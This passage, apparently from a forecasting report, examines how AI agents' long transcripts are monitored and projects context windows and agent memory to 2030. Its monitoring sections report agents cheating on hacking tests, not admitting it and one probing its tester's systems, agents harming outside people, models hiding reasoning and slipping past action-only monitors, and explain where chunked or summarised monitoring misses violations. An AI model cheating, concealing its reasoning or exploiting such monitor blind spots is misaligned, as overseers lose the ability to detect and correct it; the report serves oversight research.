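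- At token 40,000, the user mentions that the March survey contains real names and has to stay on the company's server.
- At token 410,000, the agent tidies its files and saves the March survey as "sample_b.csv".
- At token 780,000, the agent uploads "sample_b.csv" to an online charting service.

None of these steps looks suspicious alone. Together they show that the agent broke the user's rule, perhaps by accident.

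A **one-pass** monitor reads the whole transcript in a single request, so it has all the information it needs to connect the three events. However, context rot makes it harder to notice them among 900,000 tokens. Research from 2026 found that monitors miss more problems in very long transcripts than in shorter ones, so a verdict of "no problem" is weaker evidence when the transcript is long.

A monitor can read the transcript more carefully if it is split into four requests of 225,000 tokens each. But the rule is in the first piece, the renaming in the second and the upload in the fourth, so even a perfect monitor would find nothing wrong in any single piece. Overlapping the pieces helps only when related events are close together. Adding the user's rules to every piece would help more, although the monitor would still see only the upload of a file with a harmless name. More pieces also mean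 more chances of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 8% of harmless transcripts split into four pieces and about 60% of those split into 45.

**Repeated reading.** The monitor reads the whole transcript so far each time it grows by 100,000 tokens. It would reach the upload 20,000 tokens after it happened, when the company might still have time to get the file deleted, and the rule and the renaming would still be in its window. The nine readings total 4.5 million tokens, though caching makes them much cheaper. Once the transcript outgrows the monitor's window, the monitor can no longer read everything and has to drop or shorten the older text. Each reading also adds another chance of a false alarm.

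In 2025, Anthropic described a method for monitoring models that operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries. A person reads the result and looks up the originals where something seems wrong. The method is good at revealing patterns, such as an agent that clicks on the same advertisement thousands of times.

It is much worse at preserving single details. In the chart example, the first round might produce "the user explains the data and how to handle it", "the agent organises its files" and "the agent makes charts with an online tool". All three are accurate, but they omit the violation. If a summary keeps each of the three necessary details 80% of the time, all three survive one round in 51% of cases and two rounds in 26%. The 80% figure is close to the rate Salle and colleagues found for programmers' instructions.

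The table shows the cost of each method at Gemini 4 Neon's prices, excluding the monitor's reasoning and any charge for storing the cache. The second-to-last row is based on 45 summaries of 500 tokens each, which a person could read in just over an hour.

| Method | Tokens the model reads | Cost | Are the three events ever in front of one reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 900,000 | $2.70 | Yes |
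| Four pieces | 900,000 | $2.70 | No |
| Nine repeated readings, with caching | 4.5 million | $3.24 | Yes |
| Two rounds of summaries | 922,500 | $3.11 | Only if the summaries keep them |
| A person reads everything | none | 45 hours of work | Yes |

Price hardly separates the automated methods. Without caching, though, the repeated readings would cost $13.50.

### Searching a transcript

A reviewer can also start from a question, such as which files the agent sent outside the company. Searching for uploads finds the charting service, searching for "sample_b.csv" finds the renaming, and searching for "March survey" finds the user's rule. These searches take minutes, but the reviewer has to think of the question first, and no search will find a test that the agent never ran.

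Language models can make such searches more flexible. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, has model-based assistants that help a user explore transcripts and look for patterns of behaviour across them. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a more standardised tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs. It works like this:

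1. The analyst writes a specification for a type of test, with the background of the task and definitions of the activities to look for.
2. The software puts the transcript on a timeline, with one turn for each of the agent's outputs.
3. Simple programs extract recorded facts, such as when the agent compacted its context, when a person sent it a message and how many tokens it used.
4. Language models divide the run into phases and label them, using the analyst's definitions.
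5. The software produces a report in which every label links to the turns behind it.

Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to do machine learning research and write it up as a paper. The agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents and compacted its context eight times. The run generated 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 650 hours to read. Reading only the main agent's part would cut that to roughly 70 hours, but would miss the sub-agents' work, which accounted for 89% of the tokens.

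The report showed that most of the effort went into running things and producing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. A reader of the finished paper could easily have missed that. The tool's labels for sub-agents can also hide what happened, because they come from the main agent's instructions, and a sub-agent may have done something else.

The labels can also be wrong. Transect can repeat a judgment with one model or compare several models, then have another model review cases with low confidence or poor agreement, plus some random ones. Pilditch and colleagues point out that judgments can agree and still be wrong, so establishing correctness requires comparing them with an expert's. Analysts can also get different findings by choosing another model or wording the categories differently. The researchers warn that without a way to check the labels,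 such tools risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". The links to source turns are the best safeguard because they let a reviewer check a suspicious label without reading the other 13 million tokens, but they don't help with a problem that no model labelled.

### How often monitors are wrong

Besides its miss rate, a monitor has a false alarm rate, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 22 models. The researchers built 1,505 pairs of answers to the same request, one containing misbehaviour and one harmless. Some of the misbehaviour is plain, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. In other cases, a model gives in to a hint. The researchers added a remark such as "I am certain that the answer is D" to a maths question, and kept the example only if the model answered correctly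 without the remark but switched to the wrong answer with it. In the remaining cases, a model exploits a loophole in the task instead of doing the task as intended.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). The wording of the instructions also affected the results. In one version the monitor only had to answer yes or no, and in another it had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it found.

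| Monitor | Misses, yes or no | False alarms, yes or no | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence lowered the miss rate of all four monitors. It also made three of them flag far more harmless answers, while Qwen3-14B flagged fewer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request encourages monitors to over-interpret text that is easy to quote.

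False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where half the answers are bad. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad and a monitor has the error rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the yes-or-no version. It would flag 85 bad transcripts and 3,564 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 43 would be correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 2% would reduce the harmless transcripts flagged to 198, and almost a third of all flags would be correct.

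Overall figures also don't show which kinds of misbehaviour a monitor misses. In the yes-or-no version, DeepSeek-V3 missed only 1% of the plain violations but 33% of the cases in which a model gave in to a hint. But GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of the plain violations and 29% of the hint cases. A company that tests its monitor only on the kinds of misbehaviour it already knows could therefore badly misjudge the monitor.

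Training a monitor on known cases can make it more likely to miss cases unlike them. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate for such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for loophole-seeking in programming tasks rose to 86%. Training on all the data also raised the miss rate for loophole cases unlike those in training, from 49% before any training to 70%.

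These are older and mostly cheap models, since the researchers focused on those that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. The best models of December 2026 should do better. But most of the test's answers are tens to several thousand tokens long, so the miss rates are weak evidence of how models would do on a million-token transcript.

### AISI's cheating monitor

AISI used a monitor on much longer and more realistic transcripts, taken from its own tests of hacking skills. In these tests, an agent must find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system while obeying rules about what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that is outside the scope of the task. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and labels both single actions and whole runs.

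AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI hasn't published that miss rate, but it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A known miss rate can be used to correct the counts. For example, if a monitor flags cheating in 10% of runs, raises no false alarms and misses a fifth of real cases, then cheating occurred in 12.5% of runs. But cases that people found by hand are probably easier to detect than average, so a miss rate estimated from them is likely to be too low.

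Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When asked, the models didn't always acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action where it cheated.

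AISI therefore still has people review transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It says this extra checking delays its results.

### What makes monitors better

OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* reports that a weak monitor catches more misbehavior by a stronger agent when it has more computing time to reason. Access to the agent's reasoning also helps, and makes the extra computing time more useful. The monitor can also catch more by asking the agent follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them. Such questions can help even though AISI found that agents are unreliable sources, because a monitor can learn from an evasive or inconsistent answer without believing it.

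Developers can also make the agent easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons at length, because it writes out more of its reasoning. Such a model can match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly, but it uses more computation in total and presumably produces a longer record.

Monitors can recover some of the accuracy they lose on very long transcripts by reading in stages, with their instructions repeated along the way, though subtle problems remain hard to detect.

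A second monitor from a different developer is less useful the more blind spots it shares with the first. Given their error rates on yes-or-no judgments, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 would both miss the same problem only 2.6% of the time if their errors were independent. However, at least one of the two would flag 62% of harmless answers. Combining monitors makes sense mainly when each raises few false alarms.

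### Checking the result instead of the record

For some tasks, a reviewer can judge the work without reading any of the record. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At SmartBear's limit of 500 lines of code an hour, reading it would take 34,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

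Lean makes this possible by breaking a proof into very small steps, each of which applies a rule of logic to something already established. A fairly small program, the kernel, checks the steps one by one and rejects the proof if any fails. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, and a wrong step is as certain to fail at line 12 million as at line 12.

People still have to check that the theorem in the file is the right one, since a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. That is manageable here because the hypothesis is short. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, have a real part of 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. People also have to check whether the proof relies on any extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

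Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November. Reading it at the same speed would take about 150 hours. The shorter version is far more useful for a mathematician who wants to understand the argument, but it wasn't needed to establish the theorem.

Few tasks are as easy to check as this one. Easy checking requires a precise standard for the result and a check that the agent can't influence.

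| Task | What a reviewer can check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Every step, by computer | Whether the theorem states what people meant |
| The factors of a large number | Multiply them | Nothing about the answer |
| A software repair | Run the tests | Faults the tests don't cover, and changes to the tests themselves |
| A flight booking | Look in the airline's database | Whether a better flight was available |
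| A research paper | Rerun the analysis | Discarded results, and whether the question was a good one |
| Business advice | Little until much later | Most of what matters |

Even a perfect check covers only the result. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A check of the result would have shown only that the model hadn't solved the task. Similarly, a correct proof doesn't show that the agent stayed within its budget or left other people's files alone. To check the agent's conduct, someone still needs the record of its work, or at least independent logs of what it accessed.

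### Why AISI expects monitoring to get harder

UK AISI wrote in its May 2026 report that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. But these techniques depend on properties that could disappear, such as reasoning in readable text, and Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. One concerns agents with long memories. Current agents store their notes as text, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep changing their weights between sessions. A reviewer with a complete record of an agent's actions could then still be unable to read what it had learned.

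The 25 experts disagreed on whether models that reason entirely in internal states will replace those that reason in text, and on whether watching an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring actions alone as a minimum. It works when an action is obviously harmful, which the upload of "sample_b.csv" was not. They recommend that developers preserve readable records by design, invest in alternatives, and track and report changes in these properties, because some of the loss could otherwise go unnoticed.

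Seven months later AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, the transcript may contain the answer but none of the reasoning behind it.

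Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulations, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that reads only actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

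OpenAI's researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, and later stages of training could increase the second, though both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI has little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, since its own safety arguments rely on such monitoring.

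### How developers review their own agents

AI companies use agents for much of their internal work, including safety research and training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, addresses the possibility that an agent deliberately sabotages this work. It describes how companies check their agents after the work is done. Monitors flag suspicious activity, and people judge the flagged cases.

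As of early 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published anything about how well this monitoring works. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag test transcripts that contain staged misbehaviour, but later filters can discard some flagged transcripts before a person sees them. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. Employees may notice only the obvious cases, so this result may not show how well the monitor catches subtle ones.

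The chance of catching a problem is the product of several shares, and neither company has published all of them. In an invented example, monitors cover 90% of agent activity and flag 80% of the problems they read, filters pass on 80% of those flags, and people recognise 90% of the real problems they receive. Although every share is at least 80%, the company would catch only about 52% of problems. Delay matters too, because a review after the fact can't prevent the damage.

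AISI changed its own practice for that reason. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the task. It paused its riskiest tests, and by October it had added real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What outside assessors can see

Third-party assessors used to test models mainly from the outside, before release. Such tests reveal little about how a company supervises the agents it uses internally. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast releases and high computing costs were also putting the assessors under pressure.

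In September 2026 the leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed the commitment but cautioned that it might not achieve much if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the same month, recommends that assessments run continuously, cover the monitoring of internal agents and produce detailed public reports at least every three months.

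Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun giving outside evaluators such access. In October Anthropic gave it to six METR employees, and stated in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo work inside the company for four months. The team will look for signs in training, testing and internal use that models try to undermine their developers' control, and will examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

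Six people can't check a company's agents by reading. Working full-time for four months, they could read about 83 million tokens, while the earlier rough estimate is that the agents of OpenAI's heaviest users may write 195 million in a single day. They will learn more by testing the monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that assessors examine specific claims, beginning with the claim that monitors cover every place where a company uses agents internally. The next claims are that the monitors would detect an agent that had gone out of control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The claim about trust needs checking because developers often build the monitors from their own internal models.

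## 2027 to 2030: Forecasts of windows and effective memory

An agent can draw on past work through its context window or its notes, and the two may grow at very different rates. Extrapolating past growth in window size can give forecasts that are much too low or much too high. Windows grew eightfold between 2018 and 2022, from 512 tokens to 4,096. The same growth over the next four years would have led to about 33,000 tokens in 2026, a thirtieth of the real figure. At the 30-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI had measured, a window of one million tokens in mid-2025 would have reached about 160 million by December 2026, but the leading models still have about one million.

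Epoch AI wrote that very long contexts could have huge effects soon if the trends continued "even at a fraction of this pace", but it didn't make that forecast itself. Growth at a tenth of that pace, or threefold a year, would still have reached five million tokens by now.

Ten forecasters did much better in 2023. Metaculus' *When will a large language model with a context window* (2023), a question on a forecasting site, asked when a model with a window of at least five million tokens would be freely accessible. Their median answer was 6 April 2025. Meta released Llama 4 Scout, with a ten-million-token window, one day earlier. The longest window on the market when the question opened was 100,000 tokens, so the median implied growth of about 15-fold a year. Coming within a day was luck, since the forecasters put only half of their probability between July 2024 and June 2026. They were also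 right only about the advertised window. LM Market Cap's *Large Context Window AI Models* lists Scout with 1.3 million tokens, presumably because the companies that host the model don't offer the full length.

In Lee's December 2025 collection of predictions, Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that the context windows of leading models would stay around a million tokens in 2026. He assumed that longer windows would run into the limits of the transformer design, and that shorter ones were cheaper and just as effective for most tasks. He allowed for longer windows in some coding models, which benefit from reading a whole codebase. The forecast has held for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The exceptions are xAI's Grok 4.20, which LM Market Cap lists with two million tokens, and models from start-ups, such as Savant and Fern.

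Williams also gave a 55% chance that models would complete 20-hour software tasks in 2026, up from about five hours. He therefore expected tasks to become four times as long while context windows stayed the same size. GPT-6 Astra has passed 20 hours, and window sizes have not changed.

Forecasts of a technical breakthrough have done worse. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false one by a forecaster called Testingthewaters, who expected a small model at the level of GPT-4 within six months, with "effectively no 'context limit'" because it would keep updating its weights. AI Central's *The Memory Problem* quotes Nvidia researchers who wrote in January 2026 that their field might reach "a basic solution to long context in 2026". Their method compresses the context into a model's weights, and ran 35 times as fast as full attention at two million tokens. That forecast is too vague to score, but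 the leading models' windows haven't grown since it was made.

Context windows seem to grow in steps. In 2023 and 2024 developers learned to stretch position encodings, shrink the KV cache and split a text across chips, and windows grew until cost or weak demand stopped them. A line fitted to two years of data from one of these steps can measure how fast windows grew, but it can't predict the size at which growth will stop. Williams did better by asking what a longer window would cost and who needed one.

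### Forecasts that are still open

The remaining forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred. In March 2026, Latent Space's *Context Drought* predicted that windows would not meaningfully exceed one million tokens in the next two years, because there weren't enough memory chips to hold longer contexts. A host of Latent Space's podcast expected the plateau to last "five years, 10 years". Both were disputing a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that windows would become 100 times longer.

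Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also optimistic. In February 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "there's nothing preventing longer contexts from working". He described training a model on long texts and finding room for the KV cache when customers use it as engineering problems. He suggested that models may get worse on long inputs because developers train them on shorter ones. In an article on context rot, Lee quotes an earlier interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic could offer 100 million words "today". Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it might be extremely expensive. He also suspects that developers will have to replace attention before models can reason well over such lengths.

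Amodei is probably right about what is possible, since Google had a ten-million-token window working in 2024, but Anthropic still sells a window of one million. The Latent Space host overstated the limit by saying that developers "physically" couldn't even double their windows, since Subquadratic now sells a window of four million tokens. Nine months into the two-year forecast, though, the Latent Space prediction has so far held for the leading models.

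### Forecasting from the trend

The growth rate of context windows depends heavily on where the series starts. The forecasts in the table use the constant growth rate that connects a model with one of the longest windows of its time to a window of one million tokens in December 2026, and extend it for four more years.

| Start of the series | Window then | Growth per year since | Window in December 2030 at that rate |
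|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, mid-2018 | 512 | 2.4 times | 35 million |
| Claude, May 2023 | 100,000 | 1.9 times | 13 million |
| Claude 2.1, November 2023 | 200,000 | 1.7 times | 8 million |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 1 million | none | 1 million |

Thirty-fold growth would lead to 810 billion tokens, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the plateau is included. If windows grow in steps, the last row is the best guide to the next year or so. The first row covers several steps and pauses, so it is more relevant to 2030. The range of one to 35 million tokens is too wide to be much use alone.

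### Forecasting from cost

Reading a million tokens once with Gemini 4 Neon costs $3. In November 2023, the same amount of input cost $10 with GPT-4 Turbo and had to be split across several requests because the model's window was shorter. The price has therefore fallen by about a third each year. If that continues, a million tokens will cost about 60 cents at the end of 2030, and $3 will be enough to fill a window of five million tokens once.

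But this assumes that the price per token doesn't depend on the length of the input. With full attention, a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B needs about 0.14*n* + 1.31*n*² million trillion operations to read *n* million tokens, which is 1.45 for one million tokens. A fivefold drop in the cost of computation would allow 7.2 million trillion operations for the same money, enough to read 2.3 million tokens. Sparse attention would bring the result closer to five million.

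Prices may also fall more slowly. OpenAI charges $16 per million tokens for long requests to GPT-6.2 Astra. That is more than it charged for GPT-4 Turbo, though Astra is a far better model. If prices don't fall at all, the affordable window stays at one million tokens.

Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* (2026) put the June cost of filling a million-token window at $10 for Claude Fable 5 but only 14 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash. At DeepSeek's price, $3 would already pay for 21 million tokens, but the model's window ends at one million, so the price of input tokens can't be the only thing limiting window size.

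Larger windows also increase waiting time. According to AI Central's *The million token models*, a model can take more than two minutes to read a full million-token window before it starts to answer. For a model with Llama's dimensions, ten million tokens take 91 times as much computation, so the wait on the same chips would be about three hours. Savant reads four million tokens in 45 seconds, which suggests that attention methods that use less computation can eliminate such long waits.

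### The shortage of memory chips

Longer windows also need more memory, which became much more expensive in 2026. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, an ordinary memory chip for computers, cost $8.70 under supply contracts in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. Llama 3.1 70B's cache for a million tokens would fill 164 of these chips, which would have cost about $1,400 in October 2025 and $7,900 in September 2026. AI chips use a faster kind of memory, but the same three companies are the main suppliers of both and have shifted capacity towards the faster kind.

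The research firm TrendForce forecasts in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory will rise from 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while the total grows by 50%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, and spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48.

That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's estimate, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that the computing capacity the industry builds grows about threefold a year. At that rate, the capacity built each year would grow 81-fold by 2030. Even if all of it went into making each request longer, full attention would allow windows only about nine times as long. Most of it will probably go to larger models and more users.

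Predictions of when the shortage will end depend partly on who makes them. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory maker Team Group, expects the worst period to last until mid-2027 and supply not to match demand until at least the second half of 2028. SK Hynix, one of the three largest suppliers, expects a shortage until 2030. Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, because that fear leads them to sign long contracts at high prices.

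Independent analysts are more optimistic. TrendForce expects prices to stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reports that the consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors who worry that there will be too many chips. But Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for the next two to three quarters. Herbst cites Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and notes that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived.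 Memory will probably limit context windows through 2027 and matter less from 2028 or 2029.

Better designs can offset the higher prices. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs a tenth as much cache as its predecessor, which more than makes up for a 5.5-fold rise in price. But a provider that saves this much memory can serve either one customer with a ten-million-token context or ten customers with a million tokens each. While memory is scarce, serving more customers is likely to pay better. Doug O'Laughlin, a guest on the podcast that Latent Space quotes, imagined companies shrinking context instead, giving free users only about a thousand tokens.

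### Forecasting from demand

If an agent kept its entire record in its window, the window would have to be at least as long as

hours of human work in the task × new tokens per hour of that work.

GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours half the time. The earlier estimate for such a task was 240,000 to 950,000 tokens of the model's own writing, plus tool results. Assuming one million tokens for the whole record gives 25,000 tokens per hour of human work. The table keeps that figure constant and uses two growth rates for task length: the current doubling every 3.6 months and the doubling every seven months that METR found in early 2025.

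| End of year | Task, doubling every 7 months | Record | Task, doubling every 3.6 months | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 hours | 1 million | 40 hours | 1 million |
| 2027 | 130 hours | 3.3 million | 400 hours | 10 million |
| 2028 | 430 hours | 11 million | 4,000 hours | 100 million |
| 2029 | 1,400 hours | 35 million | 40,000 hours | 1 billion |
| 2030 | 4,600 hours | 116 million | 400,000 hours | 10 billion |

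The last task in the table would take one person about 200 years, so "task length" is already hard to interpret on the faster trend. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work. Even on the slower trend, though, records exceed the five million tokens from the cost method by the end of 2028.

The recent past suggests that context windows won't grow in step with task lengths. Task lengths grew eightfold between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the leading windows didn't grow. Agents compacted their contexts instead. Demand for longer windows will come from work where compaction fails, such as learning a job from a year of experience. Epoch AI estimates that a year of experience amounts to about 35 million tokens of text.

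Training may create more demand for long context windows. Epoch AI argues that longer contexts would let developers train models on longer tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from its successes. They would also help models check long outputs. But Epoch AI warns that if each training attempt takes weeks, researchers have to wait weeks to find out whether a new method works.

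### Three scenarios

The paths and probabilities below are this report's own estimates. They refer to the longest context window that at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to ordinary customers in their main models. In the plateau scenario, that window is under 3 million tokens at the end of 2030. In the steady growth scenario it is 3 to 50 million, and in the jump scenario it is more than 50 million.

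| End of year | Plateau (45%) | Steady growth (40%) | Jump (15%) | Chance of at least 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million | 10% |
| 2028 | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million | 30% |
| 2029 | 1 million | 8 million | 50 million | 45% |
| 2030 | 1 million | 16 million | 100 million | 55% |

In the **plateau** scenario, compaction, files and sub-agents remain good enough, and developers use cheaper memory to serve more customers. This is the most likely single outcome because it has been the pattern since 2024, even as tasks became much longer. Its probability is no higher than 45% because four years is longer than the plateau has lasted so far, and the memory shortage will probably end by then.

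Under **steady growth**, windows roughly double each year, in line with the longer series in the trend table. Computation gets cheaper, more models use sparse attention, and competitors gradually match each other's windows.

A **jump** depends on more conditions. Attention whose compute grows only in proportion to length, as Subquadratic describes, would have to work for difficult reasoning as well as retrieval. A large developer would then have to train a leading model with it and find customers for that model. The table shows no jump in 2027 because the shortage is likely to last through most of that year and developers need time to test a new design at full scale.

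The median forecast for 2030 is a little above three million tokens, which is within the range given by the cost method. If Altman's hundredfold increase arrives by 2030, that increase will be the jump. The plateau will last at least until 2031 if the Latent Space host's estimate of five to ten years is right.

The plateau would become more likely if another generation of main models kept million-token windows while cached text got cheaper, as happened between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It would also become more likely if a test on week-long tasks found that agents with two million tokens do no better than agents that compact at 200,000, or if memory prices were still rising in 2028.

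The clearest early sign of steady growth would be Anthropic or Google offering a context window of two to four million tokens at its standard price. Another would be OpenAI dropping its surcharge above 272,000 tokens, since that would suggest long requests had become cheaper to serve. Falling memory prices alone would be weaker evidence, because providers could spend the savings on something other than longer windows.

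The jump would become much more likely if independent tests showed Savant or Fern reasoning as well over several million tokens as over 100,000. Good retrieval wouldn't be enough, because leading models already retrieve well at a million tokens and developers haven't extended those models' context windows. A large developer adopting a similar design for its main model would be even stronger evidence.

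### Effective memory

Effective memory, the span of past work an agent can still use correctly, can grow even if windows don't. Suppose an agent compacts its context every 900,000 tokens, and each summary keeps a share *r* of the instructions that still matter. After *m* compactions, a share *r*^*m* is left. The agent still has at least 80% of those instructions as long as *m* is at most ln 0.8 / ln *r*.

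| Share kept by each summary | Compactions before less than 80% is left | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1 | about 1 million tokens |
| 90% | 2 | 2 million |
| 95% | 4 | 4 million |
| 98% | 11 | 10 million |
| 99% | 22 | 20 million |

Salle and colleagues found a rate of 81% in real coding sessions. Raising it to 98% would extend the agent's memory tenfold with the same window. Developers can achieve much of this without a better model, by having the harness restore the user's rules after every summary. Compacting at 150,000 tokens would cut every span in the table to a sixth.

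The formula somewhat overstates losses because it assumes they are independent. In Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding runs, the first summary kept 69% of the three rules on average, so the formula predicts that less than 3% would be left by the tenth. The actual figure was 36%, perhaps because some models keep rules more reliably than others. Agents can also recover lost details from files and searchable stores, as long as something prompts them to look.

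This report's forecast of effective memory, below, is rougher than its forecast of windows because there is no agreed test of effective memory. The forecast estimates how many tokens of new text an agent on a leading model can work through while still recalling at least 80% of the instructions and findings it needs.

| End of year | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 million | 1 to 15 million |
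| 2027 | 10 million | 2 to 50 million |
| 2028 | 30 million | 5 to 200 million |
| 2029 | 80 million | 10 to 800 million |
| 2030 | 250 million | 20 million to 3 billion |

The forecast starts between the one million tokens that an 81% summary supports and the roughly 15 million of new text implied by Latent Space's experience with GPT-6 Astra. The growth rate, about threefold a year, is slightly below the slower trend in task length. An agent that forgets what its user asked for will fail at long tasks, so memory has to improve for tasks to keep getting longer. Memory can improve somewhat more slowly than task length grows, because an agent can check the current state of its files instead of remembering how they got there. The low end of the range mainly reflects the weak results of memory systems across sessions.

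The high end depends on models that keep learning after release. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was "a good chance" of solving this within a year or two, though he thought most of AI's economic value wouldn't depend on it. AI Central describes early versions besides Nvidia's, such as Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into a temporary adjustment to a model's weights. An agent using such a method could retain months of work without holding the text in its window. The failed forecast from 2025 is a reason for caution, but its deadline was only six months away. There is a roughly even chance that at least one leading developer will sell an agent that learns this way by the end of 2030.

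## 2027 to 2030: The oversight workload under each forecast

The amount of text a company has to review depends on how many agents it runs, how many hours they run, and how much text each adds to its record per hour. Context window size affects this only indirectly, because agents can compact their contexts and keep working.

### A model of the workload

Three formulas turn these quantities into money and working time:

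*V* = *A* × *H* × *T*

monitoring cost per day = *c* × *V* × *p*

reviewing hours per day = *c* × (*V*/*L*) × *f* × (*m*/*R*)

Suppose a software company has 1,000 developers, each running two agents that each work four hours a day. The four-hour figure is an assumption based on Anthropic's report that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
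|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | Agents | 2,000 | Assumption |
| *H* | Hours each agent works per day | 4 | Average use of Claude Code |
| *T* | New tokens per agent per hour | 125,000 | Earlier estimate of a million tokens for eight hours' work |
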